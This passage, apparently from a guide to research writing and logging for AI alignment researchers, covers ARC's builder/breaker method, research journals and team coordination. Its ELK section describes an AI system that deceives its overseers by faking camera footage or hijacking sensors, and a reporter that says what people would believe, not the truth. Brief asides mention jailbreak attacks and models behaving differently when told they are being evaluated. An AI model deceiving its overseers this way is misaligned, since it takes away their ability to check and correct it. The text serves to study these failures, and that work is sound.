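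Her first assumption could sink the whole claim, so she looks for someone who has examined it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider using many cameras that watch one another. They think this is sensible, but that it may break down once a system can carry out sufficiently complicated plans. They also dislike the idea of people having to install more and more sensors to protect themselves from their own AI system. None of this is proof, but she has no answer to it, so she switches sides:

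"Adding sensors won't work. To plan well, the system must predict what its plan will really do, so we should train it to report that prediction."

In the second round, she notices that "dead end" goes further than anything she has read. She also can't say how a trainer would reward truthful answers about events that nobody can observe. Her reading doesn't help much with the second problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from an AI research group, describes asking a model what it thinks as the most common approach, and warns that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a trained model believes. Christiano and colleagues report that some people expect honesty on easy questions to carry over to hard ones. Others hope to manage with weaker systems, whose work people can still check piece by piece. So she writes:

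"Extra sensors help while people can still follow what the system is doing. Once they can't, we need the system to report what it has worked out, and we don't know whether we can train it to answer honestly when we can't check its answers."

This is a better claim than the one she started with, but it ends in an open question. She could keep reading, but the people she is reading don't know the answer either.

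### The costs, and when to stop

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky calls a problem wicked when it is vaguely defined and has no clear goal, so the person working on it can't tell whether they have finished. Her question is wicked in this sense, as are most of Karnofsky's.

He says he regularly feels that he knows what he thinks, then starts writing and finds that he doesn't. After a long investigation, he often realises that most of the time he spent was unnecessary. About half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or with conventional wisdom, and the people he tells had already assumed that.

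Drafting to reach a view is also hard to schedule. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky estimates that a 15-page draft often takes him 11 hours, five of which he spends failing to write anything. In GiveWell's first year, he and his colleagues planned to publish recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving 2007. Although they worked through the night and cut a lot of planned content, they published the first on December 6 and the last three around the following May. He says they were late because they had no idea how much work was left.

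Much of his advice is therefore about doing less. A writer who can't defend "these are the best charities" can switch to "these are the charities that are best by the following imperfect criteria". GiveWell's reports used to end with a section for unanswered questions. When a colleague got stuck on a question, he would ask whether to spend another 100 hours on it or write down a best guess in a few sentences, add it to the list and move on. The researcher with the sensors could likewise publish her narrower claim and list the question about training as unresolved.

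Karnofsky decides whether a piece is rigorous enough by asking how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is significantly wrong, or much less certain than the writer claims. He makes separate estimates for a reasonably smart outsider, the best-informed critic one could easily reach, and anyone in the world. As he remembers it, GiveWell became much better at keeping its donors at about the point when an outsider would have needed ten hours to find such a problem in its work.

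This standard is less reassuring in alignment than in charity evaluation. A critic of a charity recommendation can look up trial results and budgets, but a claim about systems that don't exist yet could survive ten hours of criticism because nobody has the data to refute it.

Karnofsky also recommends interruptions, preferably from someone less attached to the plan. His colleague Elie at GiveWell always wanted to be less thorough, and Karnofsky reckons he ended up three times as thorough as Elie wanted and a third as thorough as he himself had wanted. He thinks early deadlines should mainly be dates for setting a better deadline, because by then the writer will know how long the first few questions took.

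All this advice is for people who are already too conscientious. He says he would give the average person very different tips, because he believes most people who "investigate" important questions just write down a belief, cite evidence they haven't examined carefully and publish.

### Proposals and the stories in which they fail

Christiano wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He is looking for a training method that would prevent this no matter what neural networks learn, and that costs little enough for developers to use. He alternates between thinking of a method that might work and a plausible story in which it fails.

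For example, developers could build a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan that they would rate highly. In his failure story, the system's predictions are better than the raters' understanding. It finds a plan that gains control of the cameras in ways the raters can't detect, and the faked footage looks better to them than footage of any real future would.

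He doesn't know how likely this is, but it contradicts nothing he knows about the world, and that is enough for him to look for another method. He checks the story by adding detail. For example, the system might change some configuration files to create a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the story is incoherent, he expects to notice it in the details, much as someone putting an argument in order notices a missing step.

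Sometimes the story of how a method would fail is wrong, and the method survives for a while. One proposal, imitative generalization, is roughly to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data well. Christiano imagined it failing because an AI system had learned to simulate the world atom by atom, in terms that people couldn't connect to anything they cared about. Then he noticed that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He next imagined a system with a simpler but still alien model, which raised the same difficulty. He decided that this could probably happen, so he returned to improving the method.

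Working this way is quick, because it is often easier to imagine one failure than to find out how a method behaves in practice. In 2021, he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every story he can think of. If every strategy fails, he hopes to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

### The diamond in the vault

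In her first round, the researcher read the report that ARC announced in the post *ARC's first technical report*. The post recommends the report as the clearest way to understand ARC's methodology. In the report, Christiano and colleagues present the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system picks actions that lead to footage they like. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the predictor must in some sense have worked out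 that the tampering would happen. The paper proposes adding a second part, the reporter, which would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The builder suggests training the reporter on simple situations where people are confident of the right answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly when they aren't. This might well work, because the predictor has already done the hard part and the reporter may only need to translate.

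The breaker has to describe a specific situation in which the proposal fails. Suppose the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network whose links show which variables depend on which, but the two networks contain different variables. The predictor's might record what is at every point in space, while a person's records only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

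The builder hopes that training will produce a "direct translator", which finds the diamond in the predictor's network and converts the result into human terms. The breaker points out that it might produce a "human simulator" instead. This takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the two would answer as follows:

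| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the footage shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A robber takes it, and faked footage shows it in place | No | Yes |

The training data contains only situations that people can judge correctly, like the first two. Both reporters get a perfect score on them, so the scores give no reason to expect training to produce the honest one. If people sometimes made mistakes, the human simulator would score higher than the honest reporter, because it would copy those mistakes.

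The breaker only has to show that training could plausibly produce the human simulator, not that it would. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not assume that real networks reason as neatly as a Bayes net. It argues that a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about some things some of the time, and that it would be strange for a strategy to work on a messy predictor and fail on a tidy one.

In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose humans could think of 100 software vulnerabilities. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized in training for giving the wrong answer. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough human and checks all 100. It would do as well in training as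 the honest reporter, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

Christiano and colleagues go through seven more strategies and don't find one they think works in the worst case. They are less sure about some of the counterexamples than others. In particular, they think penalising reporters for using too much computation might still work with the right training data.

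Because the counterexamples were written down, outsiders could contribute. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC paid four people a total of $11,000 for ideas they had already proposed. It then expanded its list to include counterexamples to those ideas, and anyone who entered later had to address them.

### What can correct the writer

Karnofsky relies on sources and critics, who can supply facts he doesn't have. He could have thought about his charts for a year without finding out how violent early humans were. But relying on others works badly if the sources share a bias, or if nobody knows the answer, as the researcher found in her second round.

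Christiano needs no new data to test a proposal. A specific counterexample can defeat it in an afternoon and show what the next proposal has to fix. But the same few people often invent both the proposals and the counterexamples, so when they can't think of a counterexample, the proposal may be sound or they may lack imagination. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. He thinks he will at best have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them, with a lot of experimental work to follow.

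In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography, where systems have failed despite security proofs, didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano replied that in his experience theorists can usually describe the possible attacks in advance, and practitioners just don't make security a priority. He added that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways. His answer is fair, but he didn't examine the track record of this kind of reasoning.

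People also have to agree on which failure stories count. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he could tell that a story was compelling enough to abandon a method. Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and called this a pretty low bar. In the vault example, only clear failures count, which leaves less room for dispute. The system must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer and have the information to know better. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes an informal "early game" and a formal "late game", so the players can start with rough ideas and make them more precise later.

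### Objections

A writer who defends a claim early may become attached to it. Karnofsky admits that he is tempted to hold on to his initial position, and says he could be better at resisting this. His remedy is to argue the other side deliberately, and in the history example he ended up rejecting both positions, though he chose that example himself. Someone could just as easily write a weak case for the other side and become more confident in the original claim. Outside critics are probably a better safeguard, but he brings them in only after he has put a lot of work into the argument.

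Reading first doesn't avoid the problem, because people form impressions as they read whether or not they write them down. A written hypothesis at least gives a colleague something to attack. Christiano has less reason to protect any one proposal, since breaking it is half of his job, but his bar for failure stories is so low that he could discard methods that would work well in practice. Some researchers would rather find the conditions under which an ordinary training method fails and avoid them. Christiano and colleagues answer that a method that works on human-level systems may break down soon afterwards, too late for anyone to develop another.

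A reader of Karnofsky's post had a vague sense that interpretability research was heading in the wrong direction. This reader raised a different doubt, wondering whether the procedure works better for forming an opinion about something that already exists than for contributing to an unsolved problem.

This objection is partly right. Books, data and critics were available for the history question, and an alignment researcher often has none of these. But Karnofsky has also used writing to investigate whether AI could make this the most important century of all time, which nobody can look up. Even then, he had to form an opinion but didn't have to invent anything.

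The reader's own question has both parts. Whether interpretability is heading in the wrong direction depends partly on what researchers have already tried, and early drafts would help the reader decide what to read about that. Proposing a better direction is closer to what the builder does in the vault example. After two rounds, the researcher with the sensors had a clear question and no more useful sources, so she too could propose a way to train honest answers and try to break it.

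## Research logs and the tracking of hypotheses

A researcher who works by argument has to think of the ways an idea could fail. Experiments can reveal some of them, because a model may do something the researcher didn't expect. To notice this, she has to know what she expected. She may have forgotten after forty runs, but a research log can preserve what she predicted.

### What goes into an entry

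A full log entry has six parts: the question, the expectation, the set-up, the result, the interpretation of the result, and the next step. The researcher who planned to test whether adding a line that announces an evaluation makes a model refuse more harmful requests already has a question and an expectation, which is that the refusal rate will rise by at least 10 percentage points. Her set-up would include the model version, the exact wording of the added line, and her rule for what counts as a refusal.

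Suppose a researcher adds a line about evaluations to a prompt, and refusals rise by 12 points. She might interpret this result to mean that the model behaves better when it believes it is in a test, but any formal-sounding extra line might make the model more cautious. If she writes down only her interpretation, she will find it hard to reconsider a month later. She could next try a line of the same length that doesn't mention evaluations.

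In *An Unsolicited Guide to Being A Researcher*, a set of slides from his lab at New York University, Eugene Vinitsky tells students to record every experiment, including what it tested, why they ran it and roughly what happened. He also wants each experiment to change only one thing, because otherwise nobody can tell which change made the difference. If a student can't state the question in a line or two, the experiment may be changing too much.

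She can reconstruct most of an entry later from her code and output files, but not what she expected to find. Once she has seen a rise of 12 points, she may believe she expected about that much. If she had seen a rise of 2 points, she might have thought that unsurprising too, because the model already refused nearly everything. If any result would seem unsurprising afterwards, she won't notice when one should change her mind.

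Predictions also train judgement. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says that beginners learn to choose experiments by trying things, making predictions and seeing what they got right or wrong. Writing the predictions down helps because wrong ones are easy to forget. During exploration, a researcher can record "no idea, looking around" as her expectation, which will later remind her that she didn't predict what she found.

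### Daily notebooks, running results and highlights

John Schulman describes his research notebook in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, posted in 2020. When he wrote the guide, he had kept a notebook through five years of graduate school and two years at OpenAI. Every day he records what he is doing, any ideas he has, and his results, including plots and tables. Every one or two weeks, he reads all the entries and summarizes them, usually in sections for experimental findings, insights (which can come from colleagues or reading), code progress and next steps. He then often looks at the previous week to check that he followed up on everything. He also keeps a separate list of ideas that he has put aside.

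Schulman reports that he often fills in a missing piece of a puzzle when he reviews his notebook. The notebook also helps him find old conclusions, such as which training settings made a difference, and see how he spent his time. Someone who looks back over several months might find many half-finished projects, and Schulman thinks that switching problems too often is a more common mistake than sticking with them too long. He calls the notebook tremendously helpful, but he can't compare his seven years of keeping one with a similar period without one.

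The fixed headings probably help too, because an empty space under "experimental findings" makes a lack of results harder to miss than it would be in two weeks of daily entries. Vinitsky suggests a shorter review, about 15 minutes on a Friday, covering what the student did, what they learned and what remains unresolved. He also recommends keeping an overview of tested and untested hypotheses, since students will forget which ones they have already been through.

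Perez updates his log as results arrive rather than on a fixed schedule. This suits the routine he describes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* of running an experiment overnight, looking at the results in the morning, and implementing a follow-up to run the next night. He wants people who present results to add their proposed next steps immediately, in order of priority. The person who ran the experiment has usually looked at the results most closely, and other people find it easier to rank ideas than to come up with them. He also tells collaborators to count any experiment that teaches them something as a win, which is a good reason to log failed runs.

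Perez doesn't mention a regular review like Schulman's, but his weekly meetings probably serve part of the same purpose, because preparing for one means choosing which results to show and what to ask about them. He also asks junior collaborators for daily updates, but those are mainly for coordinating the team.

Nanda's separate document of striking results is most useful during exploration, when a researcher may run dozens of quick experiments that mostly show nothing. But the researcher chose these results because they are striking, so they are poor evidence of what the model usually does. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda warns against presenting only the most compelling examples and recommends adding randomly selected ones for context, which the researcher will need to take from the full log.

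### Kwa's public journal

Researchers who describe their work in public mostly do so after finishing it. Nanda's write-up of his Othello project, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, includes a detailed account of the confusing intermediate results and his decisions at each point. The account is easier to follow than a log, but he wrote it knowing how the project had ended. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Research Journals* collects notes from six months of learning about AI safety, though titles such as "Three Alignment Schemas & Their Problems" suggest short essays more than a record of experiments.

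*Thomas Kwa's research journal* is closer to a real log. Kwa, who had by then left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought junior safety researchers got poor feedback and were probably repeating one another's mistakes. He hoped people would comment on his research process or compare it with their own. The entries have weekdays and dates but no year, though the weekdays match 2023.

One of his projects concerned KataGo, a program that plays Go. Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso wanted to retarget its neural network to choose the worst move instead of the best, in order to characterise how the network plans. The early results looked promising. A sparse mask, which changed very little of the network, was enough to make it choose almost the worst move, according to the part of KataGo that evaluates positions.

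Kwa was a bit suspicious that the network might be doing something trivial, such as always moving in the corner. He adapted visualisation code to see the moves and found that the network was playing in either the top left or the bottom left corner. By then he had done about 14 days of work, and he wished he had checked earlier. He planned to train again and allow only moves on the third line from the edge or further in.

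Kwa found the problem by looking at the moves. His journal didn't help, because its first entry, on 13 November, already reports the discovery. He mentions his suspicion and the result together, so readers can't tell how strong the suspicion was beforehand. This is a guess, but he might have saved some of the 14 days if he had logged the first promising run and asked in that entry what else could produce such a good score. "It always plays in the corner" is an easy answer to think of, and he could have checked it by plotting the moves.

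On 5 December he reported the opposite experience, with a result that looked wrong and turned out to be correct. He was testing a method for circuit discovery, which means finding the connections a network uses for a particular task. He started with the simplest benchmark, tracr-reverse. Its network is a compiled program, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. That circuit has 11 connections, or edges, but his method found one with only 2 that performed almost perfectly. He suspected a bug, wrote more and more tests, and spent much of a week confused.

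The method tested whether an edge mattered by replacing its signal with the signal from a different input. One component in the middle of the network had the same output for every valid input, and the information about position was also the same each time. Replacing these signals with identical ones changed nothing, so the 2-edge circuit was correct by the method's criterion. The network may still need the other edges, since this kind of test can't detect a signal that never varies.

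Kwa investigated here because he had a definite expectation. Without the figure of 11, he could easily have mistaken a tiny circuit with a nearly perfect score for a success, much as the sparse mask had looked like good news. The expectation came from a published diagram of the circuit, though, and he explained the discrepancy by checking what the network's components were doing. The journal has no entries for the week he was confused. If he had written down two explanations at the start, "my code has a bug" and "the benchmark is easier than it looks", he might have checked the second sooner.

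The journal records how well Kwa predicted his own progress. On 13 November, he estimated that the basic code for his circuit method would take two days, and he had finished it two days later. On 27 November, he expected to get the remaining benchmarks working the next day, but over a week later he was still explaining the result on the simplest one. The journal also let Garriga-Alonso ask what had happened to some planned experiments on another project. Kwa answered that he wanted to prove a theoretical result first, and within a few days he had a proof sketch.

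### A hypothesis record with numbers

For a question like the one about KataGo, a researcher can make her expectation more precise by attaching probabilities to it. All the numbers in this record are invented, including the result:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the retargeted network plan its bad moves or follow a trivial rule? |
| Odds before the run | 3 to 1 for planning |
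| Set-up | Show the network 200 positions and plot the moves it chooses |
| Expectation | Probability that nearly all moves are in one or two corners: 0.02 if it plans, 0.8 if it follows a trivial rule |
| Result | Nearly all moves are in two corners |
| Odds after the run | 0.06 to 0.8, or about 7% for planning |
| Next step | Train again without allowing corner moves |

To update the odds, she multiplies each side by the probability of what she saw under that hypothesis. That gives 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 for planning and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the trivial rule. The probability of planning therefore falls from 75% to 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%.

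The answer depends heavily on the 0.02. A colleague who plays Go might object that a move in the extreme corner is usually close to worthless, so a network that was planning to lose might often choose one. If the researcher had written 0.2 instead, planning would have kept a probability of about 43%. After seeing the plot, someone who likes the project can easily persuade herself that 0.2 was the sensible number all along. Writing the number down beforehand keeps the result from influencing it, though the number may still be wrong.

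The exercise also helps her choose what to look at. In this record, corner moves are 40 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so she could learn a lot by spending an afternoon plotting moves. The network's score for choosing bad moves is much less informative. If she expected a high score with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis, a high score would leave the odds at 3 to 1, and spending two weeks improving it wouldn't help her decide between the hypotheses.

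Nanda gives similar advice on designing experiments, but without the arithmetic. He imagines that a hypothesis is true, works out what else would be true, and looks for an implication he can test. For most entries, "likely if it plans, very unlikely otherwise" would probably be enough, because nobody has a firm basis for choosing 0.02 over 0.03.

### Predictions and post-hoc claims

A post-hoc claim is one that a researcher forms after seeing the results she offers as evidence for it. With a dated log, she can find the entry where each claim in a draft paper first appears and compare its date with the dates of the supporting results. She can call the claim a prediction if it came before the results, and should tell readers if it came after them.

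Nanda asks researchers to keep track of this because confirmed predictions are better evidence than interpretations made afterwards. He would be sceptical of any exploratory result with a p-value above .001, because there are so many possible hypotheses. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Someone who tests 20 nonexistent effects against the usual threshold of .05 should expect one to pass. Readers who see only that result can't know about the other 19 tests, but the log would show them.

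He also cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate findings in psychology. Findings originally reported with p-values of .005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between .005 and .05. This is a good reason not to trust a result that only just passes the .05 threshold, though it doesn't show how many of the weaker findings were post-hoc.

Some useful patterns appear only after a search. Perez describes studying, with colleagues, an attack that repeatedly tries to get past a model's safety training. Their results followed a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They saw it only after they replaced the success rate with its negative logarithm and plotted that against computing power, using log scales for both. The pattern may well be real, but a sceptical reader would want to know how many other ways of plotting the data they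 tried, which a research log could show. The reader would also want to know whether the line predicted results they didn't yet have, which only new runs could show.

A post-hoc claim can be a good source of the next prediction. Kwa noticed the corner moves after the fact, but before the next training run he could have written down what he expected the network to do once corners were off limits.

### A correct prediction with the wrong explanation

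Even a prediction made at the right time can mislead, as Nanda found with his toy model. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small neural networks to combine permutations, or reorderings, mainly of five items. Five items have 120 permutations. Given two of them, the network has to output the permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

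Before the key evidence came in, Nanda had proposed that the network would convert each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with each of the 120 possible answers. The evidence seemed to support this proposal. Two patterns the algorithm predicted explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and test loss (a measure of error) fell by 70% when the researchers used only those patterns. They also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and the products in its neurons. Removing the parts the algorithm needed ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

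Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to large sets of permutations called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that sends item 1 to position 5. In their explanation, groups of neurons rule out cosets that can't contain the answer, and the network identifies the permutation by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

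They also showed why the original prediction had come true. The number of sets that two permutations share is correlated with the output patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had predicted, so the network would produce those patterns whether or not it used the matrices. They found no sign of the matrices except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number indicating whether a permutation is odd or even.

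In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later argued that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a third that combined parts of each. They tested explanations by using them to prove that a network would reach some minimum accuracy, without running it on every input. They took this approach from a paper by Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and others, which apparently came out of another project in Kwa's journal.

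Stander and colleagues became confident in the coset explanation after altering their networks in ways that should help or hurt performance if it were correct. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction. They also tried to use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks, but couldn't prove a useful one for any of them. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and they claim to understand only about half of them.

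Nanda says that a different explanation was the right one, but he doesn't name the follow-up work he has in mind. His summary may be too simple, given how many networks remain unexplained. Research on the same task continues in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026).

A log could have proved that Nanda's prediction came before the evidence, but not that a rival explanation predicted the same thing, because nobody on the project had thought of it. A hypothesis record has the same weakness. The KataGo calculation, for example, assumes that planning and a trivial rule are the only possibilities.

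One partial remedy is to add "something else" to the record as a third hypothesis. Suppose the researcher starts with 60% for planning, 20% for a trivial rule and 20% for something else, keeping the odds between the first two at 3 to 1. If she gives corner moves a probability of 0.4 under "something else", her updated probabilities are about 5% for planning, 63% for a trivial rule and 32% for something else. The 0.4 is little better than a guess. But with only two options, she would have put the trivial rule at 93%, even though she had mostly learned that planning was unlikely.

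### The costs of keeping a log

Vinitsky says that keeping a notebook takes one to two hours a week, and that some students struggle to do it because they don't see an immediate benefit. The anonymous post *Logging Research* describes a lighter system, inspired by Schulman's. Each day has a page with sections for what to do next, what was done, and random ideas. Unfinished tasks move to the next day's page. According to the post, writing something down takes less than ten seconds.

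Rereading takes longer, and without it a researcher loses much of the benefit that Schulman describes. She can still search a log that she never reviews, which helps if she remembers that it contains something useful. She could ask a language model to do the review, and AI agents can keep logs of their own runs. But *Logging Research* reports that GPT-4 gave a vague summary of a week of ideas. Schulman had some of his ideas while condensing his notes, so he might have missed them if a model had done the condensing, even a model that summarised better than GPT-4.

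Detail also has drawbacks. Vinitsky tells students that no amount of detail is too much, while Perez sometimes needs a cleaner version of his log for other people. Vinitsky's advice is compatible with Perez's experience if the log is for its author, and Vinitsky also says that a notebook shared with collaborators has to be short and clear.

But authors can lose track of their own findings too. In a month of entries, the result that should change the project may take up no more space than a note about a broken script. Kwa started his journal with six projects and wrote seven entries in just over three weeks. In the first, he reported that the promising KataGo result was an artefact and that he needed to train again with corners off limits. He didn't mention KataGo in the other six entries. He had set it aside deliberately to work on circuit discovery, but a reader who started with the second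 entry wouldn't know that the project existed.

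## Documents that coordinate teams and laboratories

Kwa could stop mentioning KataGo in his journal because he knew he had set it aside, but a supervisor or teammate would have needed him to tell them. A team's documents have to let people act on work they didn't do, often without asking the person who did it.

### What a supervisor can catch

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* describes the norms Perez uses for most of the projects he supervises outside Anthropic, the AI company where he works. Each project gets a channel on the messaging service Slack, where everyone posts everything relevant to it. Junior collaborators post near-daily updates there under the headings "last", "next" and "blockers". Under "blockers", Perez wants to hear about technical obstacles as well as fear, uncertainty, doubt and anything else that is slowing someone down.

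Suppose the researcher who is testing whether a line about an evaluation makes a model refuse more often now has a supervisor. Her update might look like this (the details are invented):

| Heading | What she writes | What her supervisor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Ran 1,000 harmful requests with and without the added line. Refusals rose from 70% to 82%. | She doesn't mention reading any of the transcripts. |
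| Next | Repeat the test on four more models. | She hasn't yet checked whether any formal-sounding line would do the same. |
| Blockers | Spent most of the day on a rule for scoring partial refusals. | Someone on another project already has a script for this. |

When Perez reads updates, he mainly checks whether someone could be working on something more important and whether they are more stuck than he expected. If they are, he can help or suggest dropping the task. The "next" line is probably the most useful of the three, because it lets him object to an experiment before anyone runs it.

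Perez doesn't promise to reply, so the writer can't treat his silence as approval. He sometimes takes one to seven days to answer a message, but he says that skimming the updates is still useful as a pulse check. He asks people to tag him when they want his opinion.

Including the full context in every message helps because Perez is involved in many projects and has often forgotten the details of an experiment since he last discussed it, and other readers may never have heard them. If the researcher writes only "refusals are up 12 points with the new line", he can't tell whether she put the line in the model's standing instructions or in the user's message, or whether she used the same requests in both conditions. If he has to ask, she may lose a night in which she could have run the follow-up.

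Perez wants prioritised next steps beside every result, which let him check the person's judgement as well as the result. When the researcher puts four more models at the top of her list, she shows that she already believes her explanation, which she might not have said outright. He can then correct both her reasoning and her plan. He hopes collaborators will eventually propose better steps than he would, so that he will mostly just have to approve them.

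Perez doesn't expect written updates to catch everything, so he also wants a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even when there is nothing to discuss, to find problems that nobody would think to raise in a group. More senior collaborators can skip the daily updates and rely on weekly meetings and occasional messages. One of his mentees commented under the post that Perez's collaborators underrate the value of overcommunicating with him and book too few meetings. A supervisor and a mentee therefore both endorse the norms, but neither can say how the same projects would have gone with less communication.

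### Shared records

An update is easy to miss after a few days. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) describes records that a team can return to later. John Hughes, an independent alignment researcher who works with Perez, wrote most of the post.

Some researchers recommend starting with a project plan that gives the motivation and research goals and lists every experiment the team can think of. Peers comment on the plan, and the team revises it. The plan also includes milestones, and these researchers warn against underestimating how long a paper takes to write.

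Once experiments begin, many of their teams keep a table in Notion, a tool for shared documents. Each row lists an experiment's name, tags, the people involved, the date of the last update and the status ("in progress" or "done"). The row opens into a page where people quickly dump figures and thoughts. The page can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow it. The team goes back to these pages when preparing slides for a mentor and starting the paper.

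A table like this would have helped a reader of Kwa's journal, because KataGo would have kept its own row no matter how many entries he wrote about circuits. But neither of the table's two statuses, "in progress" and "done", fits a project he had put aside, so a third would be useful.

Hughes and Perez apply the same thinking to code. They put the scripts for each experiment in a dated folder and number them in the order they ran. Collaborators can then find the settings and data without asking, and the team can repeat an experiment months later if a reviewer questions it. For larger projects, Hughes and Perez also suggest saving an identifier for the exact version of the code. These records preserve the details that people most often leave out of a message.

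How much of this is worth doing depends on the project's stage. In what Hughes and Perez call de-risk mode, researchers test as quickly as possible whether an idea has promise, usually in a rough code notebook. Hughes and Perez advise groups at this stage to discuss goals and next steps often and not to review one another's code thoroughly. Perez spends about 75% of his time in this mode. He tested the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting past a model's safety training with a very long prompt, in about 50 lines of code. In extended project mode, more people depend on the work and a single bug can mean repeating weeks of experiments, so the two add code review and tests.

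They also ask several questions before starting an experiment, including what result they expect and whether learning it would be useful. If a researcher answers these where the team can see them, rather than in her own log, a colleague can tell her that the experiment isn't worth running. Many of their projects also have a short daily meeting, which Hughes and Perez call essential for agreeing on priorities. So even a team with daily written updates, a plan and a table of experiments may need to talk every day.

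### Slides, memos and silent reading

Perez prefers slides for the weekly meeting. He finds them easier to pay attention to than a text-heavy document or someone talking through results without showing anything. He says this probably varies between supervisors, and considers a document of results the next best option.

The slides should contain the plots, tables and text that the presenter wants to discuss. Perez thinks concrete results let supervisors notice things they would miss in a general conversation. For example, a plot might show that nearly all of an increase in refusals came from one type of request, a detail missing from the true statement that refusals went up. He also wants a list of questions and a rough idea of how long to spend on each point, because groups tend to use up their time on whatever comes first. Preparation can take five or ten minutes, or up to an hour when there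 is a lot to explain.

Amazon adopted nearly the opposite rule in June 2004, when its founder, Jeff Bezos, emailed senior managers to ban PowerPoint from their meetings and ask for memos in full prose. He argued that writing a narrative forces people to think harder about which points matter most and how they are related, whereas slides let them gloss over ideas. The resulting memos are at most six pages long, excluding appendices.

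In *Working Backwards* (2021), former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr describe how the company uses six-page memos in meetings. Everyone reads the memo in silence at the start of the meeting, then discusses it. At about three minutes a page, the reading takes a little under 20 minutes, which leaves about 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting for discussion.

The silence mainly ensures that people have read the memo. Bezos has said that busy executives will otherwise bluff their way through a meeting. The silence probably also lets everyone form an opinion before hearing the most senior person's. Readers with a question may find the answer later in the memo without interrupting anyone, and a confident speaker probably has less chance to persuade the group to overlook a weak step in the argument.

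This takes a lot of staff time, though. Twenty minutes of reading by ten people adds up to more than three hours, not counting the writing. In his letter to shareholders for 2017, Bezos said that a great memo probably takes a week or more, because its writers have to show it to colleagues, rewrite it, leave it for a couple of days and edit it again.

Perez's preference for slides makes sense for a weekly look at new data. A plot shows a result faster than a paragraph can, and his collaborators could run an experiment every night, so a memo about the first result might be out of date before anyone read it. But bullet points could easily hide a missing step in an argument that the team is asking the wrong question, just as the researcher's claim about what "the model knows" sounded fine until she put her reasons in order.

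Amazon's experience is only weak evidence that its memos work. Bezos, Bryar and Carr helped run the practice they describe, and the company could have succeeded for many other reasons. Its memos are also mostly about business decisions, whose results eventually show up in sales or costs. If a memo about how a future AI system might deceive its developers persuaded everyone at a meeting but was wrong, there might be no comparable results to reveal the mistake.

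### Anthropic's notebooks

A large laboratory, unlike a project team, can't fit in one meeting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a reputation for coordinating its staff through long internal essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about them in February 2026, Amodei replied, "I wouldn't say I write essays internally." His latest long essay, written over the winter break, was for the public.

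Amodei told Patel that every two weeks he speaks to all the company's staff for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document, and then takes questions. The document covers three or four topics, such as new models, products, the industry and geopolitics. Employees named the talk the "Dario Vision Quest". He also posts his thoughts in a Slack channel, where he responds to questions and to concerns from staff surveys.

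Amodei does this because he can't talk to every employee individually (Anthropic had about 2,500 by then) and he thinks a message loses a lot when it passes down through six levels of management. He estimates that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture, including the fortnightly document. The document is closer to notes for a talk than to an Amazon memo, because staff mostly hear him go through it and can question him immediately.

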